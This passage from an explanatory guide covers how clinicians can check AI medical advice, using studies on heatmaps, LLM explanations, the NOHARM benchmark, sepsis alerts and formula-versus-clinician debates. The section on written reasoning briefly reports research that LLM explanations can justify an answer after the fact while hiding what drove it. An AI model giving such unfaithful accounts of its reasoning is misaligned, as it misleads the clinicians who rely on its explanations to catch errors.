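Physicians also made the opposite mistake, rejecting CORA's right answer in 33 of 50 cases when no citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in two-thirds of the disagreements where no citation seemed supportive (see the first table), so a poor citation was a reason to look further rather than keep the first answer.

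The figures for resisting wrong advice rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who doubted their own first answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch to CORA's answer. To test whether the support itself led physicians to switch, an experiment would have to randomly attach good, merely relevant and contradictory sources to right and wrong answers.

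The physicians were also told not to consult anything else, so they couldn't look for missing evidence. Physicians who can check a second guideline may resist wrong advice better than these did, though the study can't show by how much.

### Highlighted images and lists of factors

Some systems offer an explanation of how they reached an answer. Image software often provides a heatmap, which colors the parts of the picture that most affected the result. Regulators have hoped clinicians could use such explanations to catch a faulty model.

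Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Every clinician saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in three others. About half also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

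| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did little to reduce the harm from biased models. Clinicians' accuracy fell about 2 percentage points less when they saw a heatmap, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). Some of the heatmaps were plainly odd. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows its heatmap for a patient without pneumonia. The heatmap highlights features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which reveals age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

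The models in that study are now old, but a heatmap still shows only which part of an image a model used, and the clinician has to work out what in that part mattered. Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with highlighted regions as well. The last increase was not significant. Clinicians have good reason to distrust a prediction if the highlight is in an irrelevant place, but a highlight on the right organ is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

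Risk scores more often come with a list of the factors that raised or lowered them. A sepsis alert might list a heart rate of 128 and a high white cell count. The clinician can check whether each value is correct and recent, and whether something else explains it. If the patient had just climbed the stairs with a physiotherapist and takes steroids, which raise the white cell count, both values are accurate but neither points strongly to infection.

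A department can also test whether its staff read these lists. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors and their stated effects in 10 cases without telling the clinicians. If staff accept a recommended insulin dose as readily with a shuffled list as with the real one, the list is not helping them to check the dose.

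### Written reasoning

LLMs can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap but may not describe how the model reached the answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact while omitting the information that led to it. They also cite a 2023 study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

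*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial comparing different kinds of explanation. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three types of output from GPT-4. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when its first choice was wrong.

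| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first choice right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Matched a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists spot errors, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, so the radiologists had better advice to follow. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained in an analysis that adjusted for this. However, the reasoning had no significant effect in another analysis, which included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

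The radiologists' response to faulty reasoning is less consistent with careful checking. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, those who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it contained errors. If they were checking the steps, they should have hesitated more over the faulty ones. They may have compared the diagnosis with the image and paid less attention to the reasoning.

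The result for ranked lists also qualifies the earlier advice to ask for a broad list of possible diagnoses in a difficult case. The lists in Kostopoulou's trial were unranked and always included the right diagnosis. GPT-4 ranked one diagnosis first and gave reasons for it, but that diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. A clinician who wants a reminder of what to consider can ask for an unranked list.

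Separating the facts about the patient, the general medical claims and the conclusion helps clinicians check written reasoning. In the apixaban example, the explanation might read: "Her kidney function is reduced. The kidneys remove part of each dose of apixaban. She therefore needs the lower dose." Her blood test confirms the first sentence, and the prescribing information confirms the second. A clinician who checked only those two sentences would miss the error in the third, which does not follow from them because the lower dose requires a second criterion that she does not meet.

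## Finding missing and harmful steps in a recommended plan

Checking citations and reasoning tests only what a plan contains. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation also buys ibuprofen for her sore knees. Ibuprofen makes another stomach bleed more likely, but a doctor could confirm every sentence of her drafted plan and still approve it without an instruction to stop taking the drug. To notice what is missing, the doctor needs a separate list to compare the plan with.

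The reviewer has to check the plan action by action, in two passes. In the first, the reviewer asks whether each step in the plan would do this patient more good than harm. In the second, the reviewer goes through the kinds of action a plan might need and asks whether each is included and, if not, whether the patient can do without it.

### A checklist, worked on a urinary infection

Seven kinds of action cover most plans: ordering tests, starting treatments, stopping or changing drugs, counseling, referral, follow-up, and explaining which warning signs should bring the patient back. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with an uncomplicated urinary infection. The appropriate actions include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to return. The harmful ones include advanced imaging, opioid painkillers and referral to an emergency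 room.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has had burning, frequent urination for two days. She has no fever or back pain, is not pregnant and has healthy kidneys. She mentions that yesterday she started taking amoxicillin left over from an old prescription. An AI system drafts a plan: nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days, a CT scan of the kidneys, tramadol for pain, and plenty of water.

| Kind of action | In the draft | What the reviewer finds |
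|---|---|---|
| Tests | CT scan | Remove the scan, which exposes her to radiation for no benefit. Add a urine test with a culture. |
| Treatments | Nitrofurantoin, tramadol | Keep the antibiotic. Replace tramadol, an opioid, with a simple painkiller. |
| Stopping or changing drugs | Nothing | Tell her to stop the leftover amoxicillin. |
| Counseling | Drink water | Add that she should take the antibiotic with food and finish the course. |
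| Referral | Nothing | Leave empty. |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Name someone to read the culture result and change the antibiotic if the bacteria resist it. |
| Warning signs | Nothing | Tell her to return at once if she has fever, back pain or vomiting, because the infection may have reached her kidneys. |

Two of the plan's four lines should be removed, and five steps are missing. The need for follow-up becomes clear only after the reviewer adds the culture, because someone has to read the result. The referral row is correctly empty, so an empty row is not always an error, but the reviewer should be able to explain it. The details depend on local guidelines. In some places, doctors treat typical symptoms in a young woman without testing her urine, so a reviewer there would not add the test.

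### How NOHARM rates each action

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark that applies this kind of review to AI systems. Wu and colleagues published a fully revised version in July 2026. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record alone. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. For each case, specialists then picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra past illness. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant details change a system's advice.

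The researchers also asked eight LLMs for appropriate and inappropriate actions a doctor might take in each case, and condensed the 17,278 answers into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings. Each rating is a single number from 1 to 9 that reflects both whether a doctor should take the action and how much harm the wrong choice could do.

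| Rating | What the doctor should do | Harm from doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Take the action | Severe |
| 8 | Take the action | Moderate |
| 7 | Take the action | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3 | Avoid the action | Mild |
| 2 | Avoid the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Avoid the action | Severe |

Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. A severe rating for an error is lowered to moderate unless all three physicians agree on it. The physicians' ratings were within two points for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, which is close agreement for questions of this kind.

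### How often a plan could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 LLMs and four retrieval-augmented tools built for clinicians. Plans from the safest system could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and plans from the least safe in 24.6%. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, chart the paper's figures for each system, including these:

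| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask (clinical tool) | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (clinical tool) | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The differences among the four clinical tools could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so upgrading doesn't necessarily make plans safer.

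The last row shows that if the doctor took no action in any case, 37% of cases would carry a risk of severe harm and 63% would not. A system with a 15% rate of severe risk therefore reduces that risk by about three-fifths compared with doing nothing. Calling the system 85% safe would overstate its benefit, because the 85% includes cases in which doing nothing would also have avoided the risk of severe harm.

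Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so a reviewer who checks only the steps listed in the plan is looking for the less common kind.

The wording of a prompt can change how much a system leaves out. General LLMs did better when the prompt encouraged a complete answer, so clinicians have reason to ask them to cover all seven kinds of action. The clinical tools did worse with the same prompt, probably because their developers had already tuned them for medical advice. Every system also did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the clinical tools' performance dropped less.

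### Precision, recall and the weighted score

A single score has to penalize both kinds of error, because a system could avoid either one trivially. A plan with one safe step contains nothing harmful, and a plan with every conceivable step leaves nothing out. NOHARM combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate. It falls with errors of commission.
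- **Recall** is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. It falls with errors of omission.

Precision and recall both weight each action by the severity of harm, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low.

In an invented example, a 74-year-old man has a new headache, jaw pain when he chews and a spell of blurred vision. He may have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can blind him within days. Suppose the raters want five actions, with weights in parentheses: high-dose steroids today (24), blood tests for inflammation (8), an urgent scan of the artery in his temple (8), advice on protecting his bones from the steroids (1) and a follow-up date (1). These weights add up to 42. Two AI systems each draft a plan, and both plans include an unnecessary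 sinus X-ray (1).

Plan A has everything except the steroids. Its appropriate steps weigh 18, so its recall is 18/42, or 43%, and its precision is 18/19, or 95%. Plan B has only the steroids and the blood tests, which weigh 32. Its recall is 32/42, or 76%, and its precision is 32/33, or 97%.

| | Appropriate steps included | F1, all steps equal | F1, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** (no steroids) | 4 of 5 | 80% | 59% |
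| **Plan B** (steroids and blood tests) | 2 of 5 | 50% | 85% |

Plan A looks more thorough, but the man could lose his sight under it, so it ranks lower once the weights are applied. For the same reason, a busy reviewer should look first for any omission that could cause severe harm, and only then for minor gaps.

Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision on NOHARM, so what they recommended was usually sounder than it was complete.

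### How far to trust the figures

Wu and colleagues warn that their grading of omissions was very strict. An LLM compared each plan with the rated actions and often scored a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model, like a doctor, may not treat as part of the answer. The 80% share may therefore exaggerate how much the models overlooked. It better reflects what would happen if a clinician followed a plan exactly as written. The LLM grader agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

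The cases were also text only, so they provide little evidence about plans that depend on a scan or a photograph. Most raters worked in academic medical centers, where practice may differ from that in a rural clinic. The patients were outpatients with puzzling but seldom urgent problems, and the results may not apply to hospital wards or simple visits. Finally, the percentages describe written plans, not patient outcomes. A rate of 8.9% does not mean that about 9 in 100 real patients would be severely harmed, since a doctor may catch the error and many patients escape harm even when nobody does.

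Scores are now available for newer systems. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) gives LiSA's weighted F1 as 86.15%, the highest in the July study. In November 2026, Medscape's Clarus model scored 88.6%, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, which puts the best published competitors at 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. The research network behind NOHARM also runs a public leaderboard. According to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, developers submit a system, software runs the tests, and the team reviews the results by hand before publishing them.

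Two systems with the same F1 score can differ in how many dangerous errors they make, so a buyer who sees a new score also needs the severe-harm rate. The buyer also needs to know which cases produced the score, because models can be trained on the 30% of cases that the researchers have released. When the researchers deliberately trained two models on those public cases, both scored almost perfectly on them but not on the private cases. None of the systems in the July study showed that pattern.

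### What physicians left out, and what the AI left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers scored these plans the same way as the AI systems' plans.

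Access to AI modestly improved physicians' plans, whether they were given GPT-5.4 or could choose their own tools. Some physicians never used the AI they had. Those who did scored higher still, but they may have been more skilled or had easier cases, so the AI may not account for the whole difference. Even with AI, physicians scored below the leading LLMs working alone.

The transcripts suggest why. In the 222 cases where a physician messaged GPT-5.4, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that physicians left out of their plans, and physicians also included appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. The researchers calculated that if each physician had kept their own steps and added all of GPT-5.4's, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's suggestions.

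This calculation does not show why physicians left the steps out. Some may have considered a suggestion and rejected it, and others may have forgotten it by the time they wrote the plan. The strict grading can lower physicians' scores too, because a doctor who always tells patients when to come back may not think to write it down. But the combined plans scored higher even though they included both good and bad suggestions from GPT-5.4, so the steps physicians had left out added more to the score than the errors they had avoided took away.

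### Merging two lists, then pruning

The practical lesson is to combine the clinician's list with the system's before deciding what to drop:

1. Write every action from both lists on one list. Count interchangeable options, such as two suitable antibiotics, as one action.
2. Go through the seven kinds of action to find anything that both lists lack.
3. Look for steps that conflict.
4. Remove each step that would do this patient more harm than good, or whose result would change nothing.

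The order matters because a clinician who judges suggestions while reading them can lose a good one by not copying it down. Once a suggestion is on the merged list, the clinician can remove it only by deliberately crossing it out.

For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the doctor's list might include ordering a blood count, stopping the ibuprofen, and getting a stomach specialist's opinion on her ulcer before she starts a blood thinner. The software's list includes starting the blood thinner now, controlling her heart rate, a heart ultrasound, a thyroid test, and a visit in four weeks. The merged list is better than either, but it contains a contradiction, since she can't both start the blood thinner now and wait for the specialist. The doctor has to resolve this before anyone acts on the plan.

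Combined plans still need pruning, even though the researchers' plans scored well without it. NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost, and its cases were separate exercises on paper. A real patient given fifteen instructions may follow only five and skip more important ones.

### Asking a second AI system to review the plan

A clinician without a colleague to ask can get another list from a second AI system. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements of leading LLMs, in which a model revised its own plan, a second model revised the first one's plan, or one model combined plans that several had written separately. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than a single model.

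Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when reviewing a different model's work than when reviewing their own. Wu and colleagues think this is because models from different developers make partly different mistakes. Suppose a model leaves out an important step in 10 of 100 plans. If it would miss 8 of those steps again on review, it can repair at most 2 plans. A model from another developer that misses only 4 of them can repair up to 6. A weak reviewer might repair the same 6 but damage some of the 90 plans that had no gap. This may be why the choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether it came from a different developer.

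How the clinician words the request may matter just as much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs notice errors in clinical notes when given a transcript of the consultation for comparison. They planted one error in each note and measured how often the LLM scored the flawed note below the intact one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight designs, the LLMs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. Physicians may not share this weakness, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

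Rewording the question did not solve the problem. The LLM did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. If 30 of 100 notes had an omission, this method would pass 19 of those and 66 of the 70 intact notes. A pass would therefore lower the chance that a note had an omission only slightly, from 30% to about 22%.

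AI warnings about omissions are useful if someone reads them. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists likely omissions in LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 56.4% of the suggestions to be meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% for a general LLM on the same task. Both clinicians judged only 28.4% of the tool's suggestions to be meaningful, so some of the apparent false alarms reflect disagreement about what a summary should include.

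These two studies tested notes and summaries, where a record of what happened supplies the list of facts to check. A plan has no such record, so the reviewing model has to work out for itself which steps the plan should contain. The clinician can give the patient's findings to a strong model from another developer, ask it to write its own plan without seeing the first, and then have it check each step in its plan against the first plan. But if the clinician leaves out an important finding, both models may make the same mistake.

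## Weighing the recommendation against the individual patient

A plan can have accurate citations and no missing steps and still be wrong for a particular patient. The best reason to depart from a recommendation is information that only the clinician has, but clinicians can make mistakes by double-counting a finding the system has already used or by treating a hunch as a decisive fact.

A hypothetical 71-year-old man with advanced heart failure is in hospital for swollen legs when a sepsis alert fires at 2 a.m. His pulse is 112, his blood pressure is 92/58, and he is breathing 24 times a minute. On his ward, 13% of alerts are right, as in the Michigan test of Epic's model. The software recommends antibiotics and two liters of IV fluid over three hours.

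### What the clinician may know

The doctor who answers the alert may have six kinds of information that the software lacks. For each kind, the doctor has to ask whether the software already used it.

| What the clinician may know | Example for this patient | Has the system already used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examination findings | He has just had violent shaking chills | Only if someone recorded them and the software reads that part of the record |
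| His usual state | A clinic letter shows that his blood pressure and pulse have been like this for months | Possibly, if the formula compares new readings with old ones |
| Recent changes | He walked to the toilet just before the nurse took his pulse | The pulse, yes; the walk, almost certainly not |
| Unrecorded history | His daughter says he stopped taking a heart drug last week | No |
| Wishes | He does not want intensive care | Rarely, even if a form in the record states this |
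| Care available | No bed with close monitoring is free tonight | Rarely |

Some evidence suggests that physicians do have extra knowledge. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts to estimate how dangerous a bleed in the gut is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes 3,617 emergency patients with such bleeds and examines whether physicians can distinguish between patients with the same score. If the patients they admit fare worse than patients with the same score whom they send home, the physicians must be using information that the score leaves out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) made this kind of comparison in 2,893 of these patients and found suggestive evidence that physicians do have such information. It might be a patient's gray, sweating appearance or a laboratory result that a better formula would include. The physicians were also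 very cautious and admitted many patients who did not need to be admitted.

### Updating the chance of sepsis

The doctor can start from the alert's 13% and use likelihood ratios to adjust it for information the system lacked. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a new finding multiplies the odds that a condition is present. It equals the share of patients with the condition who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the condition who have it. A finding with a ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, and a finding with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

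The table applies two assumed ratios to 1,000 patients with alerts, of whom 130 have sepsis.

| New finding | Patients with sepsis who have it | Patients without sepsis who have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 870 | | 13% |
| His usual readings are just as abnormal | 20 (15%) | 435 (50%) | 0.3 | 4% |
| Violent shaking chills | 39 (30%) | 44 (5%) | 6 | 47% |

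The doctor can do the same calculation without a table. A 13% chance is odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.15. Multiplying by 6 gives 0.9, and dividing 0.9 by 1.9 converts the odds back to a 47% chance. If the man has both findings, and they are unrelated, the doctor multiplies by both ratios and gets 21%.

Few doctors will have exact likelihood ratios at 2 a.m., and a published ratio may come from patients unlike those who trigger the alert. Rough figures are still useful. If the true ratio for chills were 3 instead of 6, the chance would be 31%, still more than double the alert's figure.

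It also helps to weigh each finding before reading the software's suggestion. In an experiment described in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each new piece of information supported their first diagnosis. Those who had received diagnostic suggestions gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than those who had not. The effect is small, but it suggests that the same finding can seem stronger to someone who has already seen a suggestion.

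### Counting a finding twice

The man's fast pulse worries the doctor, but it helped to trigger the alert, so the 13% already reflects it. Suppose the doctor believes that a pulse of 112 doubles the odds of sepsis and that fast breathing doubles them again. Applying both to the alert's figure would raise the chance from 13% to 37% without any new evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that extra information never worsens the decisions of someone who combines it correctly. But if the person treats overlapping information as independent, help from an AI system can make decisions worse than no help. The paper is theoretical, but it cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically made this mistake.

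This could easily happen with CONCERN, the green, yellow and red warning tool described earlier. Schwartz and colleagues explain that its color depends partly on what nurses write in their notes, how often they write them and how often they check vital signs, because nurses do these things differently when they are worried about a patient. One nurse said that if she was concerned and the patient was red, she could cite the color as evidence that the patient needed an intervention. A doctor who hears that the nurse is worried and the patient is red may count these as two separate warnings, even though the color may largely reflect the same nurse's worry. The color still adds information if it draws on notes by other nurses or on changes over several days.

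The vendor's list of inputs shows what information a risk score uses. An LLM is harder to check, because a finding in the prompt may have had no effect on the answer. Clinicians can get a rough idea of whether the finding affected the answer by asking the question a few times with it and a few times without it, each time in a new conversation.

### Separating the diagnosis from the treatment

The alert's recommendation contains two treatments, and the doctor has to judge them separately because their benefits and harms differ. A treatment is worth giving when the chance of the condition is above a threshold:

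threshold = harm if the patient does not have the condition ÷ (that harm + benefit if the patient does)

Suppose antibiotics do ten times as much good in a patient with sepsis as they do harm in a patient without it. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor would give antibiotics at 13% or 47%, but at 4% could reasonably wait and examine the man again within the hour.

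Extra fluid can raise the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis, but this man's heart already struggles to pump the fluid he has, and two more liters could back up into his lungs. If the full dose would do him more harm than good even if he has sepsis, no probability of sepsis is high enough to justify it. The shaking chills would then strengthen the case for antibiotics but not for two liters of fluid. The doctor might give a small amount and check his breathing before giving more, or ask a heart or intensive care specialist how to support his blood pressure.

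Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. The fluid dose is so plainly wrong for this man that a tired doctor may dismiss the whole alert, leaving the patient without antibiotics he may need.

### Risk scores that arrive without context

General practitioners (GPs) often receive a score after they have examined the patient and settled on a harmless explanation. Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) studied this with nine GPs in Cornwall, England, in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*. A score, warning or test result is "decontextualised" if the clinician did not ask for it and would not normally have sought it at that point. The GPs talked through three written cases in which a serious illness was possible but unlikely. Once they had made a plan, the interviewer introduced a result that pointed to the serious illness.

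In one case, Mrs B is short of breath and anemic from heavy periods. Another clinician has ordered a D-dimer, a blood test used to look for clots, and it is positive. If the GP had put her chance of a clot in the lung at 2%, and a positive result doubles the odds, her chance is now about 4%. Anemia is still by far the more likely explanation, so a GP who looks only at the test result will overestimate the danger. But a clot in the lung can kill, so 4% may be enough to justify a scan, and a GP who considers only the most likely diagnosis may miss this.

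Burns and colleagues found that the unrequested result tended to dominate the consultation. GPs felt they had to act on it or justify not acting, and some described ordering tests or referrals mainly to protect themselves. One GP instead dismissed such results, but admitted this was risky.

A third GP used a sepsis score more helpfully, by checking the readings behind it. The score adds up points for abnormal readings such as pulse and blood pressure. The GP saw that no single reading was far from normal and wanted to know what was usual for the patient, who might always have slightly low blood pressure and a slightly fast pulse. The clinic letter shows what is usual for the man with heart failure.

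The GPs were confident that their overall judgment was better than any single score. The interviews can't show whether they were right, because the researchers wrote the cases so that the score would conflict with a low-risk picture, and had no real patient outcomes to check the GPs' judgment against.

### The broken-leg dispute

Psychologists have argued for 70 years about how far clinicians should trust themselves to spot exceptions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the best-known example, from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday. A clinician then learns that Glotz has a broken leg. His chance of going drops to almost zero, so sticking to the table would be absurd.

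Meehl still concluded that formulas predict at least as well as clinicians, and later evidence supports this. Recht summarizes a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. Formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and formulas and clinicians were within about five points of each other in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

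Grove and Meehl had already concluded in 1996, from earlier studies of this kind, that when a formula does better than clinicians overall, clinicians' departures from it must be wrong more often than right. The clinician and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so any difference between them must come from the cases where the clinician departs from the formula. Grove and Meehl argued that clinicians fail to notice this because they remember the formula's mistakes that they caught and overlook the correct predictions that they overturned. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only where the formula did better, since departures are right as often as wrong when the two perform equally well.

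Grove and Meehl also conceded that clinicians sometimes depart from a formula because of a special fact, though they often do so only because they weigh the same facts differently or inconsistently. Errors in the second kind of departure could hide the value of the first. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 80 and are right in 60 of those. In 5 of the 20 disagreements, the clinician knows a decisive new fact and is right in 4. In the other 15, the clinician only weighs the same facts differently and is right in 5.

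| Policy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the formula | 71 |
| Follow the clinician in every disagreement | 69 |
| Depart from the formula only for a decisive new fact | 74 |

A hospital that compared only the first two rows might forbid all departures and so miss the best policy. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians should depart from a formula only when the reason is clear-cut. They knew of no study that had tested whether such departures help.

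They did explain that a broken leg is such a good reason because anyone can confirm it by looking at the cast, and everyone agrees on what it prevents. The man's advanced heart failure nearly meets both conditions as a reason to refuse two liters of fluid, since an ultrasound can confirm it and its effect is well understood. His low usual blood pressure is just as easy to confirm, but people with low blood pressure can still get sepsis, so it justifies lowering the estimate to 4% and no further. A feeling that he "doesn't look septic" meets neither condition, although it may be a reason to examine him again.

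Some disagreements with software seem to depend on the clinician as well as the patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which followed five years of scans for lung clots, found that female radiologists agreed with an AI system's clot detections more often than male radiologists did. If the two groups read similar scans, some of the disagreement depended on the radiologist.

Recht's more basic objection is that the contest favors formulas almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical data and 13 of them have sepsis. Anyone who has only those data will be right most often by answering "no sepsis" every time, which gives 87% accuracy. A clinician can beat that only with facts from outside the data. But this rule misses all 13 patients with sepsis, and the winner depends largely on how errors are scored. If a missed case counts as ten times worse than a false alarm,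 the 13 misses add up to 130 penalty points, while treating everyone produces 87 false alarms and only 87 points, so treating everyone becomes the better choice.

Recht also notes that Meehl compared clinicians and formulas on questions with a short list of possible answers, and that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The old studies are therefore good evidence about sepsis alerts but much weaker evidence about AI-drafted management plans.

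Clinicians can also make too few exceptions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

### Which group the patient belongs to

A common objection to formulas is that an average can't show what is true of one person. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, accept that a model can estimate one patient's risk but argue that it can't give the certainty a diagnosis often demands, and that clinical judgment has to fill the gap. Grove and Meehl had answered a similar argument 30 years earlier. They argued that clinicians can't offer certainty either, and that probabilities matter even for a single decision. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver with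 one bullet over one with five.

They thought the harder problem was choosing which group to take the probability from. Meehl, then 75, used his own chance of dying within a year as the example. That chance rose when he added his damaged heart valve to his age, fell when he added his daily five-mile walk, and rose again when he added his thickened heart muscle, though each figure was correct for its group.

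The doctor on the ward faces the same choice. The 13% covers all patients with alerts, and the share with sepsis may be lower among those with advanced heart failure, because their readings are often abnormal anyway. A department could count these patients, but if they made up 15 of 200 flagged records and one of the 15 had sepsis, the share would be 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 32%. The narrower group matches the man better but is far too small for its figure to replace the 13%. Toma and Yusupov suggest that software could at least warn the clinician when a patient differs greatly from those used to train it.

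### A test with physicians who examined the same patients

Most studies of AI advice ask reviewers to judge written cases or notes, so the reviewers know only what was written down about the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying 660 patient visits at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Twenty-one community health workers with three-year diplomas saw the patients. At each visit, the worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments on it, and could then revise it. This produced two plans for the same patient, one without the LLM's help and one with it.

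A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the care. Afterward the physician compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which. In the early weeks, a software error always put the plan written without help first, so the main ratings cover about 450 later visits. Three academic doctors also reviewed the notes of 59 patients. The researchers chose these patients because the physician had rated the worker's first plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

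After seeing the LLM's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%, and they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95%. The academic doctors also saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had met the patients did not.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before the LLM's advice | Change after it |
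|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | −16 points |
| Examining physicians, same 59 patients | 93% | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Examining physicians, about 450 patients | 64% | −1 point (could be chance) |

The physicians did see a few small changes in the larger group. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from about 8 per 100 patients to 10.

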